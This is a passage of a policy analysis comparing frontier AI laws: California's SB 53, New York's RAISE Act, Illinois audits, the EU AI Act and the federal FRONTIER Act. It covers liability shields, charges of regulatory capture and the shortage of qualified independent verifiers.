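California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety frameworks, and the law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar disclosure rules and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

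The Illinois audits will have the same main limitation as the federal bill's annual audits, since an auditor who checks compliance can approve a company that makes modest promises and keeps them. Other states have been more tentative. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Virginia is only studying verification bodies and Connecticut has chosen a pilot.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand documents, request access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. These enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use them.

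For routine testing, the EU relies on private evaluators. Developers that sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A developer can skip the outside test only if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer makes that decision, so a shortage of evaluators increases the reliance on its judgement that outside testing is meant to reduce.

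The FRONTIER Act would replace much of the American state law. As introduced, it bars states from placing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of law this covers. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

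Companies prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones. Schruers argues that conflicting state requirements are hardest on smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, replies that states stepped in because Congress didn't act. He objected to a three-year ban on state rules, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft included this limit. The July bill bars a narrower range of state laws, but its ban has no expiry date, so his objection applies even more strongly.

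The ban on state rules has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish the federal frameworks and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. If the ban took effect at once, the country could go for months with neither state nor federal rules.

### Protection from lawsuits

A voluntary licensing scheme has to offer developers something in return for taking part. Ball proposes that certified developers get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. California's SB 813, which failed, would in its original form have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a licensed private body had certified the model. The FRONTIER Act protects verifiers but gives developers no such protection. It has less need for this incentive because it would require the largest developers it covers to take part.

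The best argument for a liability shield is that it could get developers to join a scheme without Congress having to compel them. It would also give careful companies some certainty in a field where courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means.

Shielding certified developers from liability shifts the loss to others. If a certified model helps a criminal shut down a hospital, the hospital has to pay for the damage, although it had no part in the arrangement. The developer also has less reason to fix problems it discovers after certification. And if the shield saves a developer $500 million a year in expected claims, the developer has a strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier.

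A weaker liability shield would avoid some of this. A court could treat a certificate as evidence of care but still let the victim show that the developer was careless. The protection could also lapse if the developer misled the certifier or failed to report a serious change. Developers would value this protection less, but it would mostly discourage from seeking certification those that wanted a certificate as a substitute for being careful.

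### Who supports the bill, and the charge of capture

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, Trahan outlined a substantial rewrite on 19 November. It would preserve stronger state laws and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would fill much of the gap that worries Fathom. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text.

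Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The current bill will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. On the December panel with Schruers, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive law within a year.

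OpenAI backs the requirement for independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents major technology firms, praised the June draft. Trahan's office didn't quote CCIA among the bill's supporters. CCIA wants a national standard, and a version that lets states go further gives it less of what it wants.

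Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and wants more than the July bill offers. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block risky training. He would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

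Rules like these can favour large incumbents, but that criticism applies to some parts of the plan more than others. A compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, and Anthropic had one of the strongest when Amodei proposed it. If the best freely downloadable models are about four months behind, a 90-day wait would use up three-quarters of that lead. The FRONTIER Act also puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion, which exempts nearly every newcomer from them.

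The companies' role in writing the details of AI laws is a reason for suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers the subject, told Broadband Breakfast that a federal law modelled on them would meet less resistance for that reason. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism". Some involvement is useful because companies know things that lawmakers need to know. It becomes capture when companies decide which records an auditor can't see, or write a standard so loose that everyone passes. Even short, technical definitions in a bill may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a chief executive's essay.

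### Too few people to do the work

All three designs depend on the same few hundred specialists, and a strict test of independence from the industry could exclude many of them. For instance, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether to disqualify METR because AI companies give it free computing power and its staff have friends at those companies. But a firm with no such ties might not know how to examine a frontier model.

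The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it. A large auditing firm could then handle the records and interviews, and hire a biosecurity group for the chapter on weapons. This would make scarce skills available to more assessments, but a firm without specialist expertise would be signing off on judgements that only the subcontractor fully understands.

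Verification would start late because the bill allows time for a market to develop. If the bill became law in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of August. If the first licence followed three months later, the largest developers would have until late November 2028 to retain a verifier. The verifier's first report could come as late as May 2029, more than two years after the law passed.

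The deadline could also arrive before there are enough verifiers. The one-year period begins when the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take a client, even if it can take only one. A developer that couldn't find a verifier by the deadline would be breaking the law through no fault of its own. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand, but the bill makes no exception for developers that can't find one.

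A developer that refused to cooperate could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, or about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026. A company that thought a verifier would find something expensive might pay that willingly. It would probably worry more about a court order, since the attorney general could ask a judge to make it open its records.
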